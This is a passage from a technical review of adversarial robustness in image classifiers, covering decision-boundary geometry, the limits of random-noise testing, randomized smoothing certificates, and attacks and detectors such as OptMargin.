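For ResNet-50, Paiton and colleagues report accuracy after changes of several lengths along each of the first ten directions. Dividing by clean accuracy gives the number of the 100 images for which the boundary lies within a given length:

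| Training | L2 length | 1st direction | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 17 | 12 |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 92 | 89 |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial | 0.25 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 28 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Adversarial | 1 | 60 | 40 | 28 | 19 |
| Adversarial | 2 | 97 | 94 | 85 | 81 |

At a length of 0.5, the budget used in training, every image had at least ten weak directions on the ordinary network. On the adversarially trained network, the search found no weak directions for 72 of the 100 images, and found ten for only four. The paper's abstract describes distances that "reduce" after adversarial training, but these figures and the paper's plots show that they increase.

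The weak directions remain, however. The row for adversarial training at a length of 2 looks much like the row for ordinary training at 0.25, so adversarial training seems to have moved the boundary up to about eight times as far away in all ten directions. An attacker with a large enough budget would again have many directions to choose from.

The distance also grows slowly from one direction to the next, with most of the increase in the first few directions. The image changes needed to reach the boundary are still hard to see at the fiftieth direction on the ordinary network, but become noticeable at about the twentieth on the adversarially trained one. The length of a change doesn't reliably indicate how visible it is. One change of length 1.12 made a ship look like a car at first glance, while a horse was still clearly a horse after a change of length 1.2.

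To see what happens between these directions, Paiton and colleagues took the ratio of the longest distance to the boundary in random directions within the subspace to the longest distance along its axes. This ratio was smaller after adversarial training, so the distance to the boundary varied less within the subspace. The true difference between the networks may be larger, because the comparison excludes rays that left the valid pixel range, and more of the ordinary network's rays were excluded.

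Architecture affected the distances much less than training did. Distances for a much larger wide residual network were similar to those for ResNet-50 after ordinary training and somewhat longer after adversarial training, which fits the larger network's higher robust accuracy.

On MNIST, a change of length 2 along the first direction reached the boundary for 98% of images on the ordinary network and 30% on the adversarially trained one. Along the fifth direction, it did so for 15% and 1%. These results, like Mickisch and colleagues' estimates, are compatible with He and colleagues' result for random directions, and learned thresholds may have inflated the distances.

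### A flatter boundary with more classes nearby

Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary's curvature for 50 of the CIFAR-10 images, at the points where the first ten directions meet the boundary. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter at these points and at points between pairs of test images, where it was already flatter. The difference in curvature between the two kinds of training was large within the adversarial subspaces and smaller within random ones, where neither boundary bends much.

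Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures. A boundary that bends away from an image on average can therefore still bend toward it in some directions, which would help explain how 50 perpendicular directions can all lead to the boundary.

Some of the flattening may follow from the greater distance alone. Curvature is 1 divided by a radius, so if adversarial training magnified the whole boundary around an image eightfold, every curvature would fall to an eighth without any change in shape. For random rays, the relevant quantity is curvature multiplied by the worst-case distance, as in the condition of Fawzi and colleagues' theorem. Paiton and colleagues report curvature and distance separately, so it is unclear how much flatter the boundary became relative to its distance.

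A real change in the boundary's shape could help explain why worst-case distances grow more than distances in random directions. Random rays travel farther to reach a boundary that bends away from the image than to reach a flat one, so flattening the boundary removes that extra distance. This explanation requires the curvature near the closest points to continue far from the image. The high error rates of ordinary networks under strong noise suggest that it often does not.

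Adversarial training also usually increased the variety of classes across the boundary. Paiton and colleagues recorded the class reached in each of the 50 directions and calculated the entropy of the mix, which is zero when all directions lead to the same class and highest when they are spread evenly over all nine. On ResNet-50, the average entropy rose from 1.52 to 1.70. It rose for eight of the ten original classes, most of all for deer (from 1.41 to 1.98), and fell for bird and ship.

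The effect was weaker on the wide residual network, where the average rose from 1.59 to 1.66 and only six classes had an increase. With ten images per class, the smaller differences could be due to chance. Still, the trend fits the idea that adversarial training leaves several wrong classes about equally close to the image.

### The regions of confident predictions

Salvatore and colleagues study the whole region of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, rather than starting from test images as all the measurements above do. To sample this region, they start from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly change it in the direction that most increases the probability of the class, clipping pixel values to the valid range. They stop when the probability exceeds 0.9, and collect up to a million samples per class.

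They estimate the dimension of these samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ along the samples' principal axes:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

The variance-based estimate equals $D$ if all the variances are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero. The other estimate uses the ratio of each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to the nearest. In high dimensions these distances are almost the same, so a ratio close to 1 indicates a high dimension. The number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with the dimension, so for the networks this method gives only a lower bound.

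| | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread, not how many dimensions the region has. The region normally has all 3,072 dimensions, for robust networks too, because a small enough change to a confidently classified image leaves it confidently classified.

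The starting noise is spread evenly over all 3,072 dimensions. If an ordinary network becomes confident after a small change to that noise, the samples are still mostly noise, and the ratio will be close to 3,072 whatever the region looks like elsewhere. The figure of 3,060 is therefore good evidence that noise is close to every class region, but weaker evidence about the overall shape of those regions.

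### Why the training data leave so many directions open

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that adversarial examples arise because data vary in few of the available dimensions. If the images of a class vary in only 20 dimensions, about 3,050 directions lead away from those images. A network can classify every natural image correctly and still make errors a short distance away in any of these directions, because ordinary training data contain no examples there.

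Adversarial training places examples there, but only within a ball around each training image. To be robust on new images, the network must be correct everywhere within distance $\varepsilon$ of the data, a region that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call a tube. They prove that for $n$ training images on a $k$-dimensional data surface of volume $V$, the balls cover at most about

$$\left(\frac{2\pi}{d-k}\right)^{k/2}\frac{\varepsilon^k}{V}\,n$$

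of the tube's volume, as long as $\varepsilon$ is small compared with the folds in the surface. With $k = 20$, $d = 3{,}072$ and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this is less than 1 part in $10^{22}$, even if the data extend no farther than $\varepsilon$ in each of their 20 dimensions. The share is so small because nearly all of the tube's volume lies close to its outer surface. A ball covers a point there only if its centre is almost directly below that point.

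The theorem limits only what correct classification in the balls can guarantee. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also construct an example in which a method that is correct only within the balls needs at least $2^{k/2}$ times as many training images as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is about a thousand times as many for $k = 20$. But their model lets the classifier behave arbitrarily outside the balls, whereas real networks retain some robustness on new images. All the robust accuracies in the CIFAR-10 experiments come from test images, most of which presumably lie outside the training balls.

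The low dimension of the data therefore explains why so many directions can be weak, but the number that actually are depends on how the network generalizes to the space between the balls.

### Do smaller regions make a network robust?

Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and found that the more robust ones had confident regions that were lower-dimensional and farther from random noise. They found the same pattern on ImageNet, where an ordinary ResNet-50 had a participation ratio of over 130,000 out of 150,528 dimensions.

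The samples look like noise for most networks, but for the most robust ones, some samples from the classes with the lowest dimensions are recognisable. A network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer from regions with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks cannot become fully robust until these regions are about as low-dimensional as the sets of images that people recognise. Their argument is that a region that fills nearly all dimensions must come close to every image. They support it with a toy model in which the region is a solid ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions and the image is a random point. The expected squared distance is about

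$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the ellipsoid's typical radius. Each dimension that the region lacks adds 1/6. With the radii they chose, the squared distance falls from about 500 for low-dimensional regions to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

But the formula also depends on the region's size. A ball of radius 1 that extends in all 3,072 dimensions is at a squared distance of about 468, almost as far away as a single point, at 512. A high-dimensional region is close only if it is also large, so the toy model does not show that dimension alone makes a network vulnerable.

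The confidence threshold is a more serious problem. Robust networks usually give their correct predictions on test images a probability of 60% to 70%, compared with 95% or more for ordinary networks. A threshold of 90% therefore selects typical inputs for an ordinary network but unusually extreme ones for a robust network, which could make the robust network's region look smaller.

The measured dimension and robustness can change separately. For example, halving all of a network's scores does not move its decision boundaries, so its true robustness stays the same. But the confident region shrinks, and its measured dimension may fall. An input with a class probability of 0.9 after the halving had about 0.9986 before it, if the other nine classes share the remainder equally. A fairer comparison would set each network's threshold based on its usual confidence.

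The two correlations that Salvatore and colleagues report are also not independent tests. If the search has to move far from its starting noise, the measured distance rises, and the participation ratio tends to fall because the samples resemble noise less. Adversarial training could cause both changes by making the network's scores change more slowly as the input changes. These slower changes would also make the network more robust, even if the dimension played no causal role.

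*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found the opposite relationship. They searched random slices through the input space for inputs that a network classifies confidently. Two flat subspaces usually meet only if their dimensions add up to at least that of the whole space. In three dimensions, for example, a line usually meets a plane but misses another line. The dimension of the smallest slice that reliably meets a class region therefore indicates the region's own dimension. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough, which puts every class region above 3,000 dimensions.

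Fort and colleagues concluded that networks that are more accurate or more robust to corrupted images have higher-dimensional regions. They used a different measure of dimension and did not study robustness to attacks, so this is not a direct contradiction. But it means that a lower dimension is not a general sign of a better or more robust network.

Moderate robustness does not seem to require a large reduction. One of the 18 networks, which Wong and colleagues trained with a one-step attack, has 43% robust accuracy, but the participation ratios of its classes are still between about 1,400 and 3,000. Researchers could test for a causal effect by shrinking the confident regions without training on attacks and checking whether robust accuracy rises. Salvatore and colleagues did not train any networks this way.

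### Can seven directions account for most attacks?

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, found that a few directions matter far more than the rest. They studied a convolutional MNIST network with ordinary training and 99.5% clean accuracy. The network repeatedly replaces negative numbers with zero. For each of these steps, Johnson and Rim took the difference between the values before and after it and passed this difference backwards through the weights of the earlier layers, which gave one direction in the input space. The network had seven such steps after they rewrote its pooling layers in the same form, so they obtained seven directions for each image without running an attack or computing a gradient.

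They then ran AutoAttack with an L2 budget of about 0.9, a tenth of the image's L2 norm, and it succeeded on 28.0% of the test images. When they removed the part of each adversarial change that lay in the seven-dimensional subspace, the success rate fell to 9.2%. Removing the part that lay in a random seven-dimensional subspace instead lowered it only to 25.4%.

This does not mean that two thirds of each change lay in the subspace. Attacks often stop just past the boundary, so removing a small but important part of the change can restore the correct prediction. Even removing the part in a random subspace, which should contain less than 1% of the change's squared length, undid about a tenth of the successful attacks.

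Any single adversarial change lies in a one-dimensional subspace, and removing that subspace would undo the attack completely, so the low dimension is not remarkable in itself. Notably, though, Johnson and Rim could identify much of the harmful part from the network's weights and its response to the unperturbed image. They recomputed the seven directions for every image, so the directions for all images together may span a much larger space.

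Johnson and Rim removed the seven directions from existing attacks, which shows what those attacks relied on, but they did not run a new attack restricted to directions perpendicular to the seven. This is the main difference from the work of Paiton and colleagues, who exclude each direction they find and search again, which shows what else an attacker could have used. A few directions can therefore account for most of the attacks found on a network even when many others would also work.

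The number of other directions that reach the boundary depends on the dataset and the length of the change. On the ordinary MNIST network of Paiton and colleagues, a change of length 1 reached the boundary for only about 3% of images along the third direction and fewer than 1% along the eighth. A new attack outside the seven-dimensional subspace might therefore find few adversarial examples at Johnson and Rim's budget of 0.9. On CIFAR-10, a change of length 0.5 reached the boundary in each of the first ten directions for every image, so removing seven would still leave an attacker with others.

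Johnson and Rim's training experiments also suggest that more directions matter as the budget grows. They trained one network with a penalty on how strongly its scores respond to the steps that define the seven directions, and another with 40-step PGD. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with the budget as a fraction of the image's L2 length.

| Budget | Ordinary training | Penalty | 40-step PGD training |
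|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.05 | 95.5% | 97.5% | 98.1% |
| 0.10 | 71.5% | 88.5% | 93.7% |
| 0.15 | 17.5% | 60.3% | 76.0% |

The penalty matches PGD training at the smallest budget in the table but falls further behind as the budget grows. Johnson and Rim say this happens because their directions describe the network only close to the image. A larger change can reach parts of the space where the network responds differently and other directions become weak.

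## What can random sampling prove about a defence, and what can it miss?

Random sampling can show that errors are rare around an image, but an attacker needs only one nearby error. How much an error-free sample reveals about the nearest error depends on the sample size and the shape of the decision boundary.

### How large a sample does it take?

If a network misclassifies a share $p$ of the noisy copies of an image, the probability that $k$ independent copies include no error is $(1-p)^k$. This probability falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/k$, so an error-free sample of $k$ copies shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about $3/k$. For 1,000 copies, this limit is 0.3%.

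Converting an error rate into a distance requires an assumption about the boundary's shape. If the boundary is flat, the half-space formula implies that an error rate of 0.3% corresponds to a distance of 2.75 standard deviations of the noise. With $\sigma = 0.1$, 1,000 error-free copies are therefore compatible with a flat boundary only 0.27 from the image. The table gives the sample size needed to rule out flat boundaries at other distances, again with $\sigma = 0.1$ and 95% confidence.

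| L2 distance to the boundary | Error rate it would cause | Error-free copies needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 6 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 44 | 131 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 740 | 2,200 |
| 0.4 | 1 in 32,000 | 95,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 10 million |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that running about 100,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image through a 110-layer residual network took 15 seconds on one graphics card. At that speed, ruling out a flat boundary within a distance of 0.5 would take 25 minutes per image, or almost six months for the 10,000 test images. Ruling one out within 0.6 would take about five days per image.

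The test needs far fewer noisy copies when the noise is stronger. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a flat boundary at 0.5 is only two standard deviations away, so 131 error-free copies rule it out. But this noise has a typical L2 length of 14, and the calculation holds only if the boundary is flat over that whole distance. Many networks also make so many errors in such strong noise that an error-free sample is very unlikely, however far away the nearest boundary is.

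The 95% confidence applies to one image at a time. If all 10,000 test images had an error rate exactly at the bound, about 500 would still produce error-free samples. A small sample per image can give a precise average error rate over many images but reveal little about any one of them. With 100 perturbations per image, as in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, an error-free sample shows with 95% confidence only that the image's error rate is below about 3%.

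### Errors that sampling would never find

Without the assumption of flatness, no feasible sample is large enough. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network classifies everything around an image correctly except inside a cone whose tip is 0.05 from the image. The cone opens away from the image, with its sides at 80 degrees to its axis. It would look almost like a half-space in a two-dimensional drawing, but in 3,072 dimensions nearly all directions are within a few degrees of perpendicular to the axis, so fewer than 1 in $10^{21}$ point into the cone.

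Gaussian noise of any strength lands in the cone no more often than that. At a billion samples a second, it would take more than 30,000 years on average to find the first error, yet an attacker needs a change of only 0.05 to cause one.

The boundary of this cone bends away from the image, as real boundaries tend to do near natural images, but far more sharply than they do. In tests by Ford and colleagues, the flat model was about right for most images, but their panda photograph had an error about ten times closer than the model predicted.

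### Estimating very small error rates

If each random sample has probability $p$ of being an error, plain sampling needs about $1/p$ samples to find one. Multi-level splitting needs far fewer because it approaches the errors in stages. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to neural networks. The method uses a margin $s$, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The margin is negative while the prediction is correct and reaches zero at the boundary.

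The method starts with a sample of random perturbations, 10,000 in most of the experiments, and keeps the tenth with the highest margins. The lowest margin among these becomes the first level, $L_1$. The method then duplicates the survivors until there are 10,000 again and moves each one around at random, rejecting any step that takes its margin below $L_1$. This produces a fresh sample of perturbations above the first level. The method again keeps the top tenth, and repeats the process until the level reaches zero. The error rate is the product of the shares kept at each stage:

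$$P(s \ge 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}), \qquad L_0 = -\infty.$$

Estimating an error rate of $10^{-21}$ takes about 21 stages. With 1,000 random steps per perturbation, that is roughly 200 million network evaluations instead of $10^{21}$.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on 500 properties of a small collision-detection network. Exact methods can establish that 172 of these properties have violating inputs and the other 328 have none. Plain sampling with 10 billion points missed eight of the 172. Splitting found a violation of every one, typically in about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. On image classifiers, including a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters, splitting's estimates agreed with those from plain sampling wherever errors were common enough to compare the two.

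They also used it to track an MNIST network's robustness during training with a provable defence, as the L-infinity budget rose to 0.1. Robustness to random perturbations of up to 0.2 improved, but robustness to perturbations of up to 0.3 began to decline after about 20 epochs. Training against small perturbations can therefore make a network less robust to larger random ones, at least with this defence.

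Splitting gives an estimate rather than a bound, and the estimate can be biased if the duplicated perturbations have not moved far enough apart. Cohen and colleagues decided against it because it appeared to lack a formal guarantee. Splitting works best when the margin rises gradually towards the errors. If the margin were constant until just before the edge of the cone, splitting would do little better than plain sampling.

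When an estimate falls below $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$, Webb and colleagues stop and treat it as zero. In Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$, an error rate that low would put a flat boundary at least 2.2 from the image, compared with 0.27 for 1,000 error-free samples. But a cone-shaped error region with sides at 60 degrees to its axis has a probability below $10^{-192}$, even if its tip is arbitrarily close to the image.

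A bound on probabilistic robustness is therefore useful against accidental perturbations. If they follow the stated distribution, the network makes errors no more often than the bound allows. But an attacker does not draw from that distribution, and the bound implies nothing about how close the nearest error is without an assumption about the boundary's shape. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that, against an effective attacker, the distance to the nearest error may matter more than how common errors are.

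### From a vote to a guarantee

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against attackers without any assumption about the boundary's shape, but the guarantee is for a different classifier. Instead of classifying an image once, the new classifier runs many noisy copies through the network and returns the most common class:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

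Here $f$ is the original network and $g$ is the voting classifier. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the network assigns at least a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies to one class, and $p_A$ is above one half, then $g$ returns that class for every image within an L2 distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

For example, if 99.7% of the copies agree at $\sigma = 0.1$, the radius is $0.1 \times 2.75 \approx 0.27$.

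The proof finds the worst network that is consistent with the vote. Suppose an attacker shifts the image by $\delta$. Among all networks with the same share $p_A$ at the original image, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Its share falls to

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\Big),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\delta$ is shorter than $R$. No other network can lose more votes than this one.

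The radius equals the distance in the half-space formula, but that formula applies to the original network and assumes a flat boundary. The smoothing theorem holds for a boundary of any shape, because a flat one is the worst case, but it applies only to the voting classifier. At the tip of the cone, 0.05 from the image, the original network is wrong but the voting classifier is still right, because almost none of the noisy copies around the tip fall inside the cone.

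Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the guarantee is statistical. Cohen and colleagues classify 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then 100,000 more to find a lower confidence bound on $p_A$, that class's share. They accept a 0.1% risk that a certificate is false. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius is only $3.8\sigma$.

*LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on certificates that do not rely on sampling, treats even this risk as unacceptable where a guarantee must be absolute. When the votes are unanimous, though, doubling the number of samples is enough to cut the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same radius.

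Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. Prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds using a vote among 100 noisy copies, but the vote was too close for the classifier to give an answer on 12% of ImageNet images. With 10,000 copies, this fell to 1%.

The theorem holds for any network, but the radius is useful only if the network classifies noisy images well. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on images with noise of the same strength. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply without such training. Its method needs neither noise training nor thousands of noisy copies, and is up to 494 times faster on small devices. The method calculates how the noise would spread through the network, treating all but the last layer as linear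 near the image, and then samples from that approximation.

Lin and colleagues argue that this preserves the formal guarantee. But a confidence bound based on samples from an approximation does not by itself account for the approximation's error. In the cone example, a linear approximation at the image could miss the cone. Unlike Cohen and colleagues' theorem, the method therefore depends on how the network behaves near the image.

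### Adding adversarial training

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, applied adversarial training to the voting classifier itself. To fool a vote, an attacker has to lower the correct class's average probability over the noisy copies. Salman and colleagues therefore search for the point

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \Big(-\log \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[F(x'+\delta)_y\big]\Big),$$

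where $F(\cdot)_y$ is the probability that the network gives the correct class and $\delta$ is Gaussian noise. They estimate the gradient from one to eight noisy copies during training, then train the network on noisy versions of $\hat{x}$.

The logarithm has to be taken after averaging over the noisy copies. Averaging the losses of the individual copies instead leads to an adversarial example for the original network that still works under noise, and Cohen and colleagues had found such attacks ineffective against the vote.

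The measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the voting classifier labels correctly with a guarantee that the label won't change within a given radius. The table shows CIFAR-10 results, with the best classifier chosen separately for each L2 radius. The last row is from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), which evaluated a method that removes the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and then applies an off-the-shelf classifier.

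| Method | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 43% | 32% | 22% | 13% | 7% |
| Adversarial training of the voting classifier | 58% | 48% | 38% | 29% | 18% |
| The same with pre-training and unlabelled data | 63% | 52% | 37% | 29% | 18% |
| Diffusion denoiser and off-the-shelf classifier | 57% | 38% | 29% | 11% | 5% |

Adversarial training raised certified accuracy by 11 to 16 percentage points at these radii. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5 and from 9% to 17% at 3.5. The denoising method did not match adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but the comparison is rough. Sun and colleagues used only a tenth as many noisy copies as Cohen and colleagues, which lowers the largest radius that can be certified.

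Salman and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training of the underlying network gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than training against attacks on the vote. A likely reason is that smoothing tests the network much farther from the image than adversarial training does. Noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 14, while the usual training budgets allow at most 1.74. Adversarial training makes networks more robust to random noise, but apparently not enough at these distances.

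No single noise level works well at every radius. The denoising method with $\sigma = 0.25$ certified 57% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5 but none at 1.0. With $\sigma = 1.0$ it certified 19% at a radius of 1.0, but its accuracy at radius zero was 48%, compared with 87% at $\sigma = 0.25$.

Sun and colleagues use a second voting classifier to choose the noise level for each image. The guarantee holds only within the distance over which both the chosen noise level and the predicted class stay the same. On ImageNet, the system certified 61% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 17% at 2.0. Denoising with a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 certified 64% at the smaller radius but none at the larger one.

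Certified accuracy is still far below the accuracy measured under attack. An L2 ball of radius 1.75 contains the whole L-infinity cube of 8/255, whose corners are 1.74 from the image. Salman and colleagues certified at most 25% of CIFAR-10 images at that radius, while the leading network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack within the cube. Part of the difference arises because the guarantee must also cover the many perturbations that are inside the ball but outside the cube.

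### Noise as a sanity check

Random sampling can expose a weak defence even when it cannot prove that a defence is strong. Gradient masking hardly moves the decision boundary, so random noise should cause about as many errors as it did without the defence.

Ford and colleagues tested this on published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already traced to gradient masking, including JPEG compression, reducing the number of brightness levels, and randomly resizing and padding the image. None of these defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, whereas training on noise did. Ford and colleagues argue that the designers could have discovered the problem themselves by running this test. It takes little compute because it needs no attack and measures a common type of error.

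A defence that fails the check can still be useful. PGD training on MNIST, for example, gives a network real robustness to L-infinity attacks but makes it less accurate in Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues treat this network as an exception because its boundary is far from flat.

Passing the check is even weaker evidence. Training on uniform noise made Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network much more robust to noise but left its robust accuracy at zero under AutoAttack. Networks that collapse during one-step adversarial training also tolerate random noise well but fail against PGD. Even where the boundary is flat, better accuracy in noise may mean only that the worst-case distance has grown slightly and is still far below the attack's budget.

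### Voting in a small cube

Region classification, the defence that prompted the study by He and colleagues, takes a vote like randomized smoothing but uses uniform noise from a small cube and has no guarantee. Their attack on it, OptMargin, looks for examples that survive the vote. For an image $x$ of class $y$, the attack minimizes

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert^2 + c\sum_{i=1}^{20}\max\Big(0,\; Z(x'+v_i)_y - \max_{j\ne y} Z(x'+v_i)_j\Big),$$

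where $Z$ stands for the network's class scores and $c$ sets the balance between the two parts. Nineteen of the shifts $v_i$ are random, perpendicular to one another and equally long, and the last is zero. Each term in the sum is positive while the network still classifies that copy correctly, so the sum reaches zero only when no copy has the correct class clearly in front.

The table gives the accuracy of region classification on 100 images from each dataset, with 100 votes per image.

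| Images | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 99% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 95% | 89% | 71% | 79% |
| OptMargin | 1% | 10% | 5% | 5% |

Twenty copies were enough for the attack to defeat a vote among 100, probably in part because its shifts are longer than the defence's. On CIFAR-10, the attack's shifts have an RMS length of 8 levels, compared with about 2.9 for the defence's random points in the cube.

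OptMargin also needed only slightly larger changes than Carlini and Wagner's attack. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average L2 length rose by 0.07, from 0.18 to 0.25. A flat boundary would explain most of this increase. Each random shift has an L2 length of 1.74, but its component perpendicular to the boundary is typically only 0.031. Among 19 shifts, the largest such component toward the correct class averages about 0.06, so an example that far past the boundary would typically stay misclassified under all of them. On the ordinary MNIST network, the increase was about four times what a flat boundary would require, possibly because the boundary there bends more tightly around adversarial examples.

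This failure does not contradict the smoothing theorem. The noise in the CIFAR-10 cube has a standard deviation of about 0.012 per pixel value. Gaussian noise of that strength could certify a radius of at most 0.044, even with 100,000 unanimous votes. OptMargin's changes were more than five times as long. A vote that protects against them needs much stronger noise and a network that can classify images despite it.

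### Detecting an attack from the surrounding boundary

He and colleagues instead built a detector that used the distances and neighbouring classes from the much wider ray search. On the ordinary MNIST network, it separated OptMargin examples from benign ones with an accuracy of at least 90.4%, whatever the mix of the two. The lower limit comes from the 9.6% of benign images that it wrongly flagged. On the PGD-trained MNIST network, it missed 14.5% of the OptMargin examples, so its accuracy could be as low as 85.5%.

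Even a 9.6% false-alarm rate is high for practical use. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, the detector raises about 100 false alarms for each real detection.

The detector's accuracy also depended heavily on which attack it was trained on. After training only on Carlini and Wagner's examples, it missed 74% of OptMargin examples on the ordinary MNIST network and between 40% and 57% on the other three networks. After training on OptMargin examples instead, it missed at most 7.4% of Carlini and Wagner's. FGSM examples, which tend to lie farther from the boundary, were harder to recognise. Even a detector trained on them for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network missed 33% of them and wrongly flagged 20% of benign images.

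He et al. did not test the detector against an attacker who knows about it and adapts. OptMargin shows how such an attack might work, since it defeats region classification by including an approximation of the defence in its objective. An attacker could similarly penalize short distances to the boundary in random directions. This would take more computation, because each distance requires many evaluations of the network. The attacker would also need a smooth substitute for the measured distances, because they change in jumps.

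Later research gives little reason for confidence in detectors of this general kind. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) states that adaptive attackers routinely bypass detectors based on image reconstruction, feature statistics, changes in prediction or learned classifiers. This is a passing remark in a review of earlier work and does not mention He and colleagues' detector.

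Kaul and colleagues propose a detector that also examines an image's neighbours, but these are other images rather than random points. It compares the image's neighbours in the network's feature space before and after each pixel value is rounded to a prime number, with a secret key determining how each value is rounded. They report strong results, including against adaptive attacks. These results do not show whether an attacker could imitate the boundary distances around a benign image, which an attacker would need to do to fool the detector of He and colleagues.
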